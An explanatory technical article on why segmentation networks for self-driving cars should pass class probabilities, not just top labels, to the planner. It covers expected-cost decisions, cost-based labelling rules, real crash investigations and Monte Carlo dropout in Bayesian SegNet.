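# Reporting Uncertainty Between Object Classes in Segmentation for Autonomous Driving

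## What a segmentation label says and what it leaves out

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to one class from a fixed list, such as road, sky, car or pedestrian. Self-driving cars commonly use it to interpret camera images. The result looks like a picture of the street with the road in one colour, the people in another and the buildings in a third. A neural network computes a probability for every class at every pixel, and most systems then keep only the most likely class.

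Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla (2015), in *Bayesian SegNet*, gave an early reason to keep more than the label. They wrote that a car may segment an object as a pedestrian, but its uncertainty "with respect to other classes such as street sign or cyclist" can strongly affect how the car should behave. The paper says little else about driving. It presents a method for obtaining uncertainty from a segmentation network, and its experiments use still images with no vehicle or driving decisions, so they did not test this plausible claim.

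### From scores to one class

People choose the list of classes before they train the network, and the lists differ between datasets. CamVid, the set of driving images that Kendall and colleagues used, has 11 classes, including "pedestrian", "bicyclist" and "sign-symbol". Cityscapes, a widely used collection of urban street scenes, has 19 in its usual form, and none of them means "cyclist". The labelling instructions in *TAG* (2026), a paper on adapting a general-purpose segmentation model, count a visible cyclist on a bicycle under both "rider" and "bicycle", and keep both classes separate from "person". According to *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), "traffic sign" covers only the front of a sign that the authorities put up to inform road users. The pole has its own class, and the back of the sign goes into a leftover class called "static", so the label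 for a sign depends on which side faces the camera.

The network's final layer gives each pixel one raw score per class. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

Here f_c is the score for class c, and the sum runs over every class on the list. The exponentials make all the values positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Kendall and Gal (2017) call the result a probability vector in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* A plainer name is "class distribution".

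An invented pixel scores 2.0 for pedestrian, 1.8 for cyclist and 0.6 for street sign, and its scores for all other classes are too low to matter. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12. A second pixel, with scores of 6.0, 1.0 and 0.0, gets a probability of about 0.99 for pedestrian and less than 0.01 for each of the others.

The last step is usually argmax, which keeps only the class with the highest probability. *Center-guided Classifier for Semantic Segmentation of Remote Sensing Images* (2025) writes out the operation for images taken from above, and it works the same way on street images. Both invented pixels now have the label "pedestrian", so the output no longer distinguishes them. Software that receives only this label can do little except treat it as certain, in effect using a one-hot distribution, which puts all the probability on a single class.

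Keeping only the labels greatly reduces the amount of data. Kendall and colleagues ran their CamVid images at 360 by 480 pixels, which gives 172,800 labels per image, compared with 1.9 million numbers for the full class distributions. Labels are also enough for some purposes. *C-DFF* (2026), a diagnostic method for validating driving perception in simulation, starts from a map with one of 19 labels at each pixel and keeps the labels discrete when it shrinks the map. But it uses them only to sort other evidence by object type, not to steer a car.

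The 0.48 and 0.40 are softmax scores, which compare the classes with one another. Kendall and colleagues point out that softmax approximates relative probabilities but does not measure the model's overall uncertainty. A pedestrian score of 0.48 also doesn't guarantee that 48% of the things with that score are pedestrians.

### From the label to the brakes

Most driving systems are chains of separate programs. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes the state of the art as predominantly modular, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lays out the usual order. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to find the objects around the car, classify them and estimate their positions and speeds. A forecaster, often called the prediction module, takes that list of objects and projects their paths several seconds ahead. The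 planner uses the forecasts to choose the car's path and speed, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. The rival design is end-to-end driving, which in its purest form trains one network to go straight from sensor data to driving commands and doesn't need a list of objects.

Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, notes that object detection in the perception module typically outputs only a bounding box (a rectangle or cuboid around the object) and a class label. McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argued that because an early misclassification affects every later component, each component should at least pass on its uncertainty, and the next one should be able to use it as input. They observed that most segmentation algorithms did not do this.

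Their example was a crash in May 2016. By their account, the perception component of a driver-assistance system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky, and the error passed into motion planning and led to the driver's death. Kendall and Gal cite the same crash and suggest that a system able to assign high uncertainty to its mistake might have avoided it. They may be right, but neither paper shows that the network in that car would have been uncertain about the trailer. If a network is confident in a mistake, reporting its probability does not keep the error from reaching later parts of the system.

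In Autoware, an open-source driving stack, the interface between perception and planning carries more information than Kapse's summary suggests. Autoware's *Perception* documentation says the message sent to the planner gives each object a probability that it exists, a list of class labels with a probability for each, its position and motion with error estimates, its shape, and a set of predicted paths with a confidence for each. (Autoware counts forecasting as part of perception.) The format can therefore carry "pedestrian 0.48, bicycle 0.40", but the software that receives it may not use the second number. Autoware's *map_based_prediction* page, from an older build, lists simply the object's label among the forecaster's inputs. ROS Index's *autoware_object_recognition_utils package from autoware_core repo* describes a helper library, shared by perception and planning, with a function for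 "probability-based classification selection", which sounds a lot like picking the most probable class (argmax).

Autoware's *Planning* page lists what the planner receives: the objects, a cloud of obstacle points with no shape or velocity, a grid marking free space and blind spots, and the state of the traffic lights. The planner also has the map and the car's position and speed. It sends the control module a trajectory, which is a sequence of positions with speeds and accelerations.

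The object message has twelve possible labels, including "pedestrian" and "bicycle" but not street signs. A signpost would presumably reach the planner from the map or as a few unlabeled obstacle points. So doubt between a pedestrian and a street sign is, in this software, close to doubt about whether any road user is there, and it might show up in the existence probability as much as in the list of classes.

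### Pedestrian, cyclist, street sign

Kendall and colleagues picked their three classes well, because they differ in almost everything a driver cares about.

The classes differ most plainly in how they move. A sign stays where it is. A pedestrian walks at about 1.4 metres per second and, having little momentum, can stop or turn within a step. In three seconds the pedestrian covers about four metres, while a cyclist at 5 metres per second covers 15 but can't turn back without slowing down first. The area the cyclist might reach is therefore longer and narrower. Three seconds is a realistic forecasting horizon. McAllister and colleagues put the usual limit at about 3.3 seconds, the time a car doing 30 metres per second takes to cross the 100-metre range of a typical lidar. Researchers are still studying how far a forecaster should treat the classes separately. Boekema, Moustafa and colleagues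 (2025) tested this component by component in *Road User Specific Trajectory Prediction in Mixed Traffic Using Map Data*.

The three group differently by vulnerability. Traffic researchers call both pedestrians and cyclists "vulnerable road users" because neither has a car body around them, and a collision that would dent a bumper against a signpost can kill either one. Considering only the harm of a collision, confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist matters much less than mistaking either for a sign, but it is a serious error for forecasting.

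Right of way also depends on an object's class, and the rules vary by country. Commonly, a driver must yield to a pedestrian on a marked crossing, while a cyclist riding in the road takes or gives priority much as a car would. A sign has no right of way but may assign it, so a car that mistakes a stop sign for a person may brake for the supposed person and still fail to follow the sign.

These confusions are realistic. Kendall and colleagues found that their network was often uncertain around cyclists, who look like pedestrians, and that it was much more uncertain about signs and cyclists than about road or sky.

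### Entropy, and two sources of doubt

Engineers often boil a class distribution down to one number, its entropy:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. With natural logarithms, the invented pixel with class probabilities of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12 has an entropy of about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. The confident pixel has an entropy of about 0.06. Entropy therefore distinguishes the two pixels, even though they have the same top label.

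What it can't do is name the competitor. Swap the second and third numbers, so that street sign has 0.40 and cyclist 0.12, and the entropy is still 0.97. The top label is still "pedestrian", too, although the likeliest alternative is now a fixed piece of metal instead of someone moving at 5 metres per second. This is a live design choice. In September 2026 Autoware's developers added a data type for segmented lidar points, and ROS Index's *autoware_point_types package from autoware_core repo* lists its contents beyond the point's position: one class, one probability and an entropy. Software reading such a point can tell that the label is shaky and has no way to tell what else the point might be. (One of Autoware's lidar segmentation programs does publish class probabilities as well, as a separate output.)

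Researchers usually distinguish two causes of uncertainty. Data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from the observation. A person far down the road may fill only a few dozen pixels, and more training cannot restore the missing detail. Glare and overexposure also remove detail. Kendall and Gal's network showed more data uncertainty for distant objects and along the edges of objects, where one class meets another.

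Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from the limits of what the network has learned, and more training data would reduce it. McAllister and colleagues describe it as a measure of familiarity. If all the bicycles in the training images were upright, a recumbent one might cause model uncertainty even in perfect light. In one of Kendall and Gal's street scenes, the network failed to segment a footpath, and model uncertainty was raised there but data uncertainty was not. Presumably the image was clear enough, but the training data included too few similar footpaths.

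The two kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies. Data uncertainty may clear up within a second or two as the car gets closer or the glare passes. An unfamiliar object may remain unfamiliar at any distance, and the lasting fix is to collect more examples and retrain the model.

### Pixels and objects

To brake for a pedestrian, a planner needs that person's position and speed, but semantic segmentation only assigns a class to each pixel. Two people walking side by side may form a single patch of "pedestrian" pixels because they share a label. Instance segmentation separates them by giving each object its own tag, as *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains. One road user can also be split between two classes. In a Cityscapes image, a cyclist is a patch of "rider" on top of a patch of "bicycle", and the planner has to treat the two as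 one object with one speed.

A further step has to group the labelled pixels or points into objects. Autoware's *Perception component design* describes a lidar version in which a network labels each point and a clustering step then builds objects from the labelled points. If the pixels or points within one object disagree, or agree only weakly, the system also has to combine their class distributions into one for the whole object, which is a separate problem.

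The gap between pixels and objects affects how one should judge a segmentation network. McAllister and colleagues argued that missed objects and phantom objects matter more than exact boundaries or pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the correct label. If a network misses a distant child who fills forty pixels of a CamVid-sized image, its pixel accuracy on that image falls by only about 0.02 percentage points.

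## When a second possible class changes the right driving decision

A self-driving car can kill somebody if it mistakes a person for a signpost, but confusing a wall with a building usually changes nothing. The case for reporting more than the top label starts from that difference. The best action depends on what an object is, but the perception system can't always identify it before the car has to act. A planner that receives the remaining possible classes and their probabilities can then choose better than one that receives only the most likely class.

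The best action depends on the class, since drivers pass signposts at full speed but slow down for a child at the kerb. How long a car can wait to identify the class depends on its speed, its braking and its distance from the object. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop. If an unclear figure stands 40 metres ahead, the car can hold its speed for roughly 1.6 seconds before it has to brake that hard to stop short. That is often long enough for a better look, but the figure may still be unclear at 16 metres because a parked van half hides it or because the network's training images contained nothing like it.

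The argument depends mostly on the claim about the planner, which may not hold. The uncertainty between classes may not change the best action, the probabilities may be wrong, or the planner may lack the time or methods to use them.

### An imaginary intersection and a real trailer

McAllister and colleagues gave the fullest early statement of the argument in 2017. In their view, perception should output its uncertainty rather than a hard decision, and the forecaster should turn that uncertainty into probabilities for where other road users will be. Only the last stage has to commit, because a car can follow only one path. For that choice they recommended Bayesian decision theory, which means taking the action with the best average result across the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is.

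They illustrated this with an imaginary intersection. A self-driving car approaches while an oncoming car prepares to turn across its path. The perception network detects the other car but misses that it is in the turning lane with its indicator flashing. If the network passes on only its top answers, the forecaster receives no sign of a turn, and the two cars crash. A network that reports probabilities might make the same mistake in its top answer, but it would also report some probability that the indicator is on. The forecaster could then estimate how likely the other car is to block the way, and the planner could hold the self-driving car back.

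Nobody tested this scenario in an experiment, and it works only if the network gives the indicator a noticeable probability. The uncertainty here is about a turn signal and a lane, but the same reasoning applies to an object's class.

McAllister and colleagues considered having perception pass on its uncertainty as a set of samples, each a complete version of the scene, but thought this would be of limited use in a car that has to react in real time. Ten objects with three possible classes each can combine into 59,049 versions of the scene. McAllister and colleagues called the choice of a good representation an open problem and knew of no work on forecasting from uncertain input.

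McAllister and colleagues' real example, the white trailer that a Tesla mistook for bright sky in May 2016, supports their argument less well than it seems to. The bright-sky explanation came from Tesla, as DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) reported. McAllister and colleagues cite an investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, but NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) describes other obstacles to braking. The car's automatic emergency braking needed the camera and the radar to agree. The camera system was trained to recognise vehicles from a large set of rear-end images, so the side of a trailer would not have counted as a true target. NHTSA also asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers about their emergency braking systems, and none had designed one, up to the 2016 model year, to brake for vehicles crossing the car's path.

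US accident investigators similarly found that the Tesla's automation was not designed to identify the crossing truck and could not do so, according to EHS Today. Class probabilities help little if no class covers the object in the road, or if the braking rules would exclude it anyway.

The radar is a better example. *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016) quotes a person familiar with a briefing at which Tesla gave US Senate staff two theories. Either both sensors missed the trailer, or the camera missed it and the computer dismissed the radar signal as false, possibly as coming from an overpass or a sign. The Jordan Times reported a tweet, since removed, in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the radar "tunes out" objects like an overhead road sign so that the car doesn't stop for no reason. If the second theory is right, the software had evidence of something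 solid ahead but rejected the dangerous explanation in favor of a harmless one.

### Expected cost

Bayesian decision theory turns the planner's choice into a sum. For each action, the planner multiplies the cost of that action under each class by the probability of the class, and adds up the results:

EC(a) = Σ_c p_c · C(a, c)

C(a, c) is the harm expected from action a if the true class is c, and the cost matrix lists these values for every action and class. The planner takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

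Suppose a car approaches an upright shape at the edge of its lane. The losses below are invented and have no units. They cover everything that might follow, including the chance that a person steps into the road or that the car behind fails to stop.

| Action | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Street sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Slow down | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Brake hard | 4 | 6 | 12 |

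Braking hard for a sign is riskier than braking hard for a pedestrian because following drivers who can see a pedestrian will be ready for the stop, but they won't expect a car to stop suddenly beside a signpost.

If perception assigns 0.50 to pedestrian, 0.45 to cyclist and 0.05 to sign, braking hard has an expected loss of 0.50 × 4 + 0.45 × 6 + 0.05 × 12 = 5.3. The expected loss is 8.7 for slowing down and 77 for keeping speed, so the car should brake hard. If the last two probabilities are swapped, so that sign has 0.45 and cyclist 0.05, braking hard rises to 7.7 and slowing down falls to 6.3, so the car should slow down. The top label, its probability and the entropy (0.86) are the same in both cases, so a planner that received only these could not distinguish the two cases, even though the best action differs.

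In that pair of cases, treating the label as certain makes little difference. The planner would brake hard both times, and its expected loss in the second case would be 7.7 when 6.3 was possible. The difference is much larger when the most likely class is the harmless one. With probabilities of 0.60 for street sign and 0.40 for pedestrian, the label is "street sign" and the planner keeps its speed, which has an expected loss of 40, compared with 5.2 for slowing down.

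In this table, braking hard is better than slowing down for a pedestrian or a cyclist, and keeping speed is better for a sign, so slowing down is not the best action for any known class. A planner that treats every label as certain will therefore either keep its speed or brake hard, even for a shape that might be a person, when a sensible driver would slow down.

With only pedestrian and sign possible, and p as the probability of a pedestrian, the expected costs are 100p for keeping speed, 2 + 8p for slowing down and 12 − 8p for braking hard. Keeping speed is best if p is below about 2.2%, braking hard is best if p is above 62.5%, and slowing down is best in between. The lower limit is 2 / (2 + 90), because slowing down adds a cost of 2 if the object is a sign and saves 90 if it is a pedestrian. If keeping speed towards a pedestrian cost 1,000 instead of 100, the limit would drop to about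 0.2%. The decision can thus depend on the difference between two very small probabilities, so reporting them helps only if they are accurate.

The table also covers a single, final decision, while a real planner decides again many times a second. Slowing down gives the cameras more time to collect evidence, so it is more useful than the table shows. McAllister and colleagues counted this among the advantages of their approach, since a planner that receives uncertainty estimates can act partly to reduce the uncertainty, for instance by moving to get a better view. A shape 80 metres away rarely requires a reaction yet, so the planner can usually wait another half second with almost no loss.

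### When the doubt makes no difference

Braking hard is the best action in the table for both a pedestrian and a cyclist. Since an expected cost is a weighted average, braking hard is also best for any split of probability between the two. Kendall and colleagues found that their network was often uncertain between these classes, but with these costs, reporting that uncertainty would not improve a planner's decision.

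The same is true whenever one action is best under every class that is still plausible. A car waiting at a red light should stay where it is, whatever is on the pavement. A car with something large and solid in its lane should avoid it, whatever its class. In the Florida crash, the uncertainty that mattered was whether there was an obstacle at all, not whether it was a truck, a bus or a wall.

The detail a planner needs also depends on how many different responses it can make. If it responds the same way to everything that moves, a broad class is enough. In *Hierarchical Insights*, Dreissig, Piewak and Boedecker (2024) trained a lidar model to fall back on classes such as "dynamic" when it could not determine a more specific class. A planner with more options may need to know whether someone is walking or cycling to choose between passing ahead of them and waiting, even though "brake hard"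 was right for both in a table with three actions.

The argument shows that class probabilities can change the best action, and under what conditions. Only measurement can show how often those conditions occur in real traffic.

### Putting the costs on labels

Costs can also enter earlier, at the point where the software picks the label. In 2019 Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, kept the usual output of one label per pixel but replaced the rule that chooses it. Their cost matrix has a row for every label the system could output and a column for every class the pixel could really belong to. The rule picks the label k′ with the lowest expected cost:

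label = argmin_k′ Σ_k p_k · C(k′, k)

This is the same sum as before, with labels in place of actions. If every wrong label has the same loss λ, the expected loss of label k is λ(1 − p_k), which is lowest for the most probable class. The usual argmax rule is therefore best when all mistakes are equally bad, so that mistaking a person for road is as bad as mistaking a tree for a building. It keeps the number of mistakes down without taking account of which mistakes they are.

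To see how much the costs matter, Chan and colleagues changed only this last step in a trained DeepLabv3+ network, using images from the Cityscapes validation set. They kept the matrices small by sorting the classes into six groups: road, other flat ground, static objects, traffic signs and lights, humans, and vehicles. They then wrote two matrices by hand.

The "altruistic" matrix favours people outside the car. Labelling a human as road carries a penalty of 1,000, and labelling road as a human carries a penalty of 1. If those are the only two possibilities, a pixel gets the label "human" once the chance of a human passes 0.1%. The "egoistic" matrix favours the passengers, for whom hitting a building is more dangerous than hitting a human. Labelling a building as a human carries a penalty of 1,000, and the reverse carries a penalty of 1. Chan and colleagues chose these values ad hoc and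 did not claim that they accurately represent anyone's ethics. They called the usual rule "robotistic".

They also set the costs so that the software would never output "sky", on the grounds that overlooking the sky endangers nobody. In a car that relied on segmentation, this rule would at least have kept the software from labeling a white trailer as sky.

For the class "person", in the part of the image where the road usually lies, the three rules gave these results:

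| Rule for choosing the label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (argmax) | 89.87% | 94.98% |
| Altruistic | 41.12% | 99.81% |
| Egoistic | 93.88% | 70.07% |

The altruistic rule had higher recall (the share of real person pixels labelled "person") than the usual rule, missing 0.2% of them instead of about 5%. Its precision (the share of pixels labelled "person" that really showed a person) was lower, because false person pixels were about 13 times as common. The software labelled roughly 2.4 times as many pixels "person" as there were. The egoistic rule missed three in ten person pixels. All three rules used the same network and probabilities, so the differences come entirely from the costs.

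The missed pixels mostly belonged to people who were partly hidden, for example behind a car or around a corner. Drivers worry about people stepping out from behind parked cars, so the gain in recall is more valuable than five percentage points might suggest. But Chan and colleagues tested only the labels and left the effect on path planning as an open question, so their results don't show whether a car using the altruistic rule would hit fewer people.

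A more basic problem with putting the costs here is that a cost-weighted label is still a single label, and it hides the alternatives just as the usual one does. Under the altruistic matrix, "person" may mean a 99% chance of a person or a 0.2% chance. Suppose the shape at the edge of the lane has a 10% probability of being a pedestrian and a 90% probability of being a sign. The altruistic matrix assigns a cost of 1,000 to labelling a person as a sign and 100 to the reverse, so the label is "person" whenever the probability of a person is above about 9%, as it is here. A planner that treats this label as certain brakes hard, at an expected cost of 11.2 on the earlier table, compared with 2.8 for slowing down. This applies caution twice, first in choosing the label and then in choosing the action.

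A fixed matrix of label costs also can't adjust to the situation. The harm of mistaking a pedestrian for a sign depends on the car's speed, its path and who is behind it, and the planner has this information while a segmentation network doesn't. Suppose a motorcyclist is following closely, which adds 5 to the cost of braking hard under every class. With probabilities of 0.50 for pedestrian, 0.45 for cyclist and 0.05 for sign, braking hard now costs 10.3 and slowing down costs 8.7, so slowing down becomes the better choice.

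The two matrices also have little bearing on confusion between pedestrians and cyclists. Chan and colleagues put "person" and "rider" in the same group and set the penalty for confusing them at 0.1, a ten-thousandth of the penalty for labelling a human as road. That low penalty is reasonable for the harm of a collision, but not for forecasting how each will move.

*Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (2019), an earlier paper by the same group, derives the penalties for errors from the data instead of from anyone's judgement. Its method divides each class's probability by how common the class is in the training images, which amounts to a larger penalty for missing a rare class. Signs and people are both rare compared with road, so the rule finds more of them. But it doesn't account for how much harm a miss would cause, so a rare kind of fence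 would get the same boost as an equally rare kind of road user.

### Who sets the costs

Chan and colleagues mainly wanted to make an ethical point. Software that outputs labels needs a rule for choosing them, and the usual rule, argmax, has a built-in cost matrix that treats all mistakes as equally bad. A team that keeps argmax has therefore decided, probably without noticing, that overlooking a person is no worse than any other mistake. In the long run, they argue, such a choice weighs human lives against other considerations, so engineers should not make it on technical grounds alone.

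They describe several ways of making it and endorse none. One way is to look for a rule that is right in itself, regardless of its consequences. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving wrote that the "protection of individuals takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations", which Chan and colleagues note could be read as a ban on ever mistaking a human for anything else. Taken literally, the ban would make driving impossible, because softmax never gives any class a probability of exactly zero and the software would have to label every pixel "human". McAllister and colleagues described the same problem when discussing how to score a planner, since a car designed only to avoid collisions never moves.

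One could instead compare the consequences of different matrices, as the precision and recall figures partly do, or poll the public. Polling also has a problem, because a large international survey about unavoidable crashes found strong differences between cultures.

Penalties on actions seem easier to argue about than penalties on labels, whoever sets them. There is evidence on what happens to a pedestrian hit by a car at a given speed, and on how often hard braking leads to a rear-end collision. The harm from a wrong label depends on everything the planner does afterwards, so a regulator could not easily check a company's reasons for assigning a penalty of 1,000 to one confusion and 100 to another.

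Companies already build judgements about harm into their software, and the public may hear of them only when something goes wrong. In May 2024 a Waymo robotaxi without passengers hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), one condition for such a collision is that the perception system "assigned a low damage score to the object". The filing doesn't define the score. Presumably it estimates how much harm hitting the object would do, in which case the perception system's output already included an estimate of harm, and the estimate for the pole was too low. Waymo updated the software and the map for all 672 vehicles.

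### Needless braking

One objection is that a car that acts on small probabilities will brake for shadows. A network classifies many objects on every trip and assigns each some probability of being a person. Passengers would hate the needless braking, and it could injure people.

Needless braking can injure people. Claims Journal (2025) reported that NHTSA investigated the robotaxi company Zoox after unexpected braking led to two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists. One of the faults Zoox then corrected could make the car brake too hard out of excessive caution when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. According to NHTSA (2025), the recall covered 258 units.

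NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) records a similar investigation of 1,194 vehicles from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Washington Times (2024) reports 10 collisions in 7,632 incidents, or about one in 760. Cruise said the causes of unexpected braking included wrong responses to a "perceived risk ahead" and errors about the vehicles close behind.

A risk of one in 760 is small, so if collisions were the only harm, the penalty of 12 for braking hard beside a sign would look too high next to the 100 for keeping speed towards a pedestrian. With a penalty of 3 instead, braking hard would beat slowing down once the chance of a pedestrian passed 14%, rather than the 62.5% in the original table. But falls inside the car, delays and irritated passengers are reasons to raise the penalty again. Cruise's rate also comes from its own cars and streets, and hard braking on a fast road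 may be more dangerous.

Expected cost already includes a penalty for needless braking, so if a planner brakes too often, the fault is in its inputs rather than the method. Either the penalty is too low or the probabilities are wrong. Wrong probabilities are a serious problem. If only one in a thousand of the objects with a reported 3% chance of being a pedestrian is a pedestrian, the car will slow for all of them, almost always needlessly.

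Reporting probabilities can reduce needless braking if the probabilities are good. For example, a network might label 100 objects "street sign", of which ninety have a 0.1% chance of being a pedestrian and ten have a 40% chance. A planner that receives only the labels can at best use the average chance, about 4%. On the original table it should then slow down for all 100, for a total penalty of about 233, since keeping speed past all of them would bring a penalty of 409. A planner that receives the probabilities slows down only for the ten, which reduces the total penalty to 61.

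Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) used uncertainty in a similar way on labels in *MetaFusion*. They first applied the rule that favours rare classes, which finds more people but also produces more false detections. They then used a second, smaller model to filter the additional "human" segments, removing those it predicted to be false from measures such as the segment's entropy and the gap between its two most likely classes. On Cityscapes, this gave a better balance between missed people and false detections than adjusting the class weights alone.

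Designers who worry about false alarms but have no such measure tend to use blunter rules, which can also be dangerous. Tesla's requirement that camera and radar agree is one example. Uber's test cars followed another, which the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described in its report on a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. When Uber's software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The delay was the same length whether the hazard was almost certain or very doubtful. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because of concerns about false alarms. In Tempe, the delay began 1.2 seconds before the impact.

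After the Florida crash, Tesla described a more gradual scheme, quoted in Just Auto's *Tesla to make more use of radar for autopilot*. The cars would at first only record where radar detected road signs, bridges and other fixed objects, and compare when they would have braked with what the driver did. Once the data showed false braking would be rare, the cars would begin to brake mildly on radar alone. Braking force would rise with confidence and reach full strength at about 99.99% certainty of a collision.

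If we read that last figure as a rule for minimizing expected harm, it implies that a needless full stop is about 10,000 times as bad as the harm that full braking prevents compared with milder braking. That ratio is hard to defend for a car that drives itself, but it makes more sense for a driver-assistance system, because the driver is also supposed to brake.

### Planning for the worst case

A planner could also ignore probabilities and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If the shape may be a pedestrian, a cyclist or a sign, the worst costs in the table are 100 for keeping speed, 10 for slowing down and 12 for braking hard, so the car slows down. This rule needs only a list of the possible classes, which helps if the probabilities are unreliable. In the example, it leads to the same action as minimizing expected cost over the wide middle range where slowing down is best.

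The worst-case rule chooses badly when a pedestrian is either very likely or very unlikely. With a 95% chance of a pedestrian and a 5% chance of a sign, it slows down, at an expected cost of 9.6, when braking hard would have an expected cost of 4.4. With a 0.1% chance of a pedestrian, it also slows down, at an expected cost of 2.0, compared with 0.1 for driving on. Because softmax gives every class a nonzero probability, the car would slow for every signpost unless someone set a threshold below which a class is ignored. Setting that threshold is itself a judgement about costs. In the example, the right threshold was 2.2%, which follows directly from the costs in the table.

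McAllister and colleagues mention a compromise in which the planner accepts only paths whose probability of a collision stays under a fixed bound. The planner can then choose among the remaining paths based on comfort and travel time, but it can't exceed the bound to save time. It still needs the probability that the shape at the edge of the lane is a person to work out which paths are allowed.

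## Measuring uncertainty class by class

A planner that weighs the possible classes of an object needs a probability for each one, and any segmentation network with a softmax layer produces these in a single run. Kendall and colleagues thought these probabilities were not enough, because softmax always divides 100% among the listed classes, even where a slightly different network trained on the same images would divide it quite differently. Their 2015 network, Bayesian SegNet, also measures how much each class's probability varies.

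### Leaving dropout switched on

Bayesian SegNet builds on SegNet, in which an encoder shrinks the image to a small grid of abstract features and a decoder expands the grid back to full size and scores every pixel. Kendall and colleagues added dropout, a common way to stop a network from memorising its training images. At each training step, dropout switches off a random half of the units in certain layers, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

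Engineers normally turn dropout off after training and scale the weights to compensate, a step known as weight averaging. The network then gives the same output every time it receives the same image. Monte Carlo dropout leaves the random switching on:

1. Run the image through the network with a random set of units off, and store the softmax probabilities.
2. Repeat this with a new random set each time, for T passes in all.
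3. For each pixel and class, take the mean of the T probabilities. The class with the highest mean becomes the label.
4. For each pixel and class, take the variance of the T probabilities. This is the uncertainty for that class.

The justification is Bayesian. Many different settings of the weights would fit the training images about equally well, and the prediction would ideally be an average over all of them, weighted by how plausible each is. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, but Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani had shown that dropout approximates it, with each random pass acting as a draw from the plausible networks. If the draws agree about a pixel, the training images largely determine its class; otherwise, the network has model uncertainty.

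In theory, dropout belongs after every convolutional layer, but Kendall and colleagues found that this slowed learning too much. They got the best results with dropout only around the middle of the network. They suggest that the outer layers detect edges and corners, which any plausible network would detect in much the same way.

### What the CamVid tests showed

On the CamVid street scenes, Bayesian SegNet did far better than SegNet on the small classes that matter to a driver:

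| CamVid result (%) | SegNet | Bayesian SegNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian accuracy | 57.2 | 73.8 |
| Bicyclist accuracy | 30.7 | 54.6 |
| Sign accuracy | 29.5 | 67.9 |
| Accuracy over all pixels | 88.6 | 86.9 |
| Mean intersection over union | 50.2 | 63.1 |

Intersection over union is the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover. The mean over classes gives every class equal weight, so it can rise while accuracy over all pixels falls. These scores set a record in 2015 but are now only of historical interest.

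Most of the gain probably came from training with dropout, not from the repeated passes. Kendall and colleagues separated the two effects in a smaller version of the network. Without dropout, its mean intersection over union was 46.4%. Training with dropout and then turning it off raised this to 55.7%, and 50 random passes raised it only to 55.8%. In overall pixel accuracy, sampling beat weight averaging after about 6 passes and stopped improving at around 40. Repeated passes are therefore worth the extra computation only for the uncertainty estimates, if at all.

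Bayesian SegNet added a moderate amount of computing time. On the graphics card used for testing, SegNet took 35 milliseconds per image, and Bayesian SegNet took 90 milliseconds for ten passes. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers about 0.8 metres in the extra 55 milliseconds.

To test the uncertainty estimates, Kendall and colleagues ranked the pixels by confidence. The network was right on 86.7% of all pixels, 98.5% of the most confident half and 99.7% of the most confident tenth. Leaving out the least confident tenth raised accuracy to 89.5%, so the network was right on about 62% of that tenth. That tenth contained roughly 29% of all errors, while the most confident half contained about 6%. Uncertainty was also highest for the classes that the network labelled least accurately and that appeared least often.

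These results show that the network tends to be uncertain where it is wrong, but not whether the correct class is among those it is uncertain about. For example, nobody checked whether the variance for "bicyclist" was high when the network labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian.

That question couldn't have been answered from the overall uncertainty map, because each of its values averages the variances of all the classes. Suppose the predictions vary across passes between pedestrian and cyclist at one pixel, and by the same amount between pedestrian and street sign at another. Both pixels get the same shade on the map. The method computes a variance for each class, but averaging them discards the distinction called for in the paper's introduction.

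### Which classes compete

A variance per class still doesn't show which class gains probability when another loses it. For that, one needs the covariances between classes. Write the true label as a list y with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Let p be the class distribution from one pass and m the mean over all passes. Then:

diag(m) − mmᵀ = E[diag(p) − ppᵀ] + Cov(p)

Here diag(m) is a square table with the values of m on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, mmᵀ is the table of all products m_i·m_j, and E is the average over passes. The left side is the covariance of the label y if its probabilities are m. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within a pass and represents data uncertainty. The second is the disagreement between passes and represents model uncertainty.

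The equation is exact. The average of diag(p) is diag(m), and Cov(p) equals E[ppᵀ] − mmᵀ, so the E[ppᵀ] terms cancel. *Uncertainty Estimations by Softplus normalization in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the two terms on the right as sums over T passes. *Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) derives the same kind of split from the law of total covariance.

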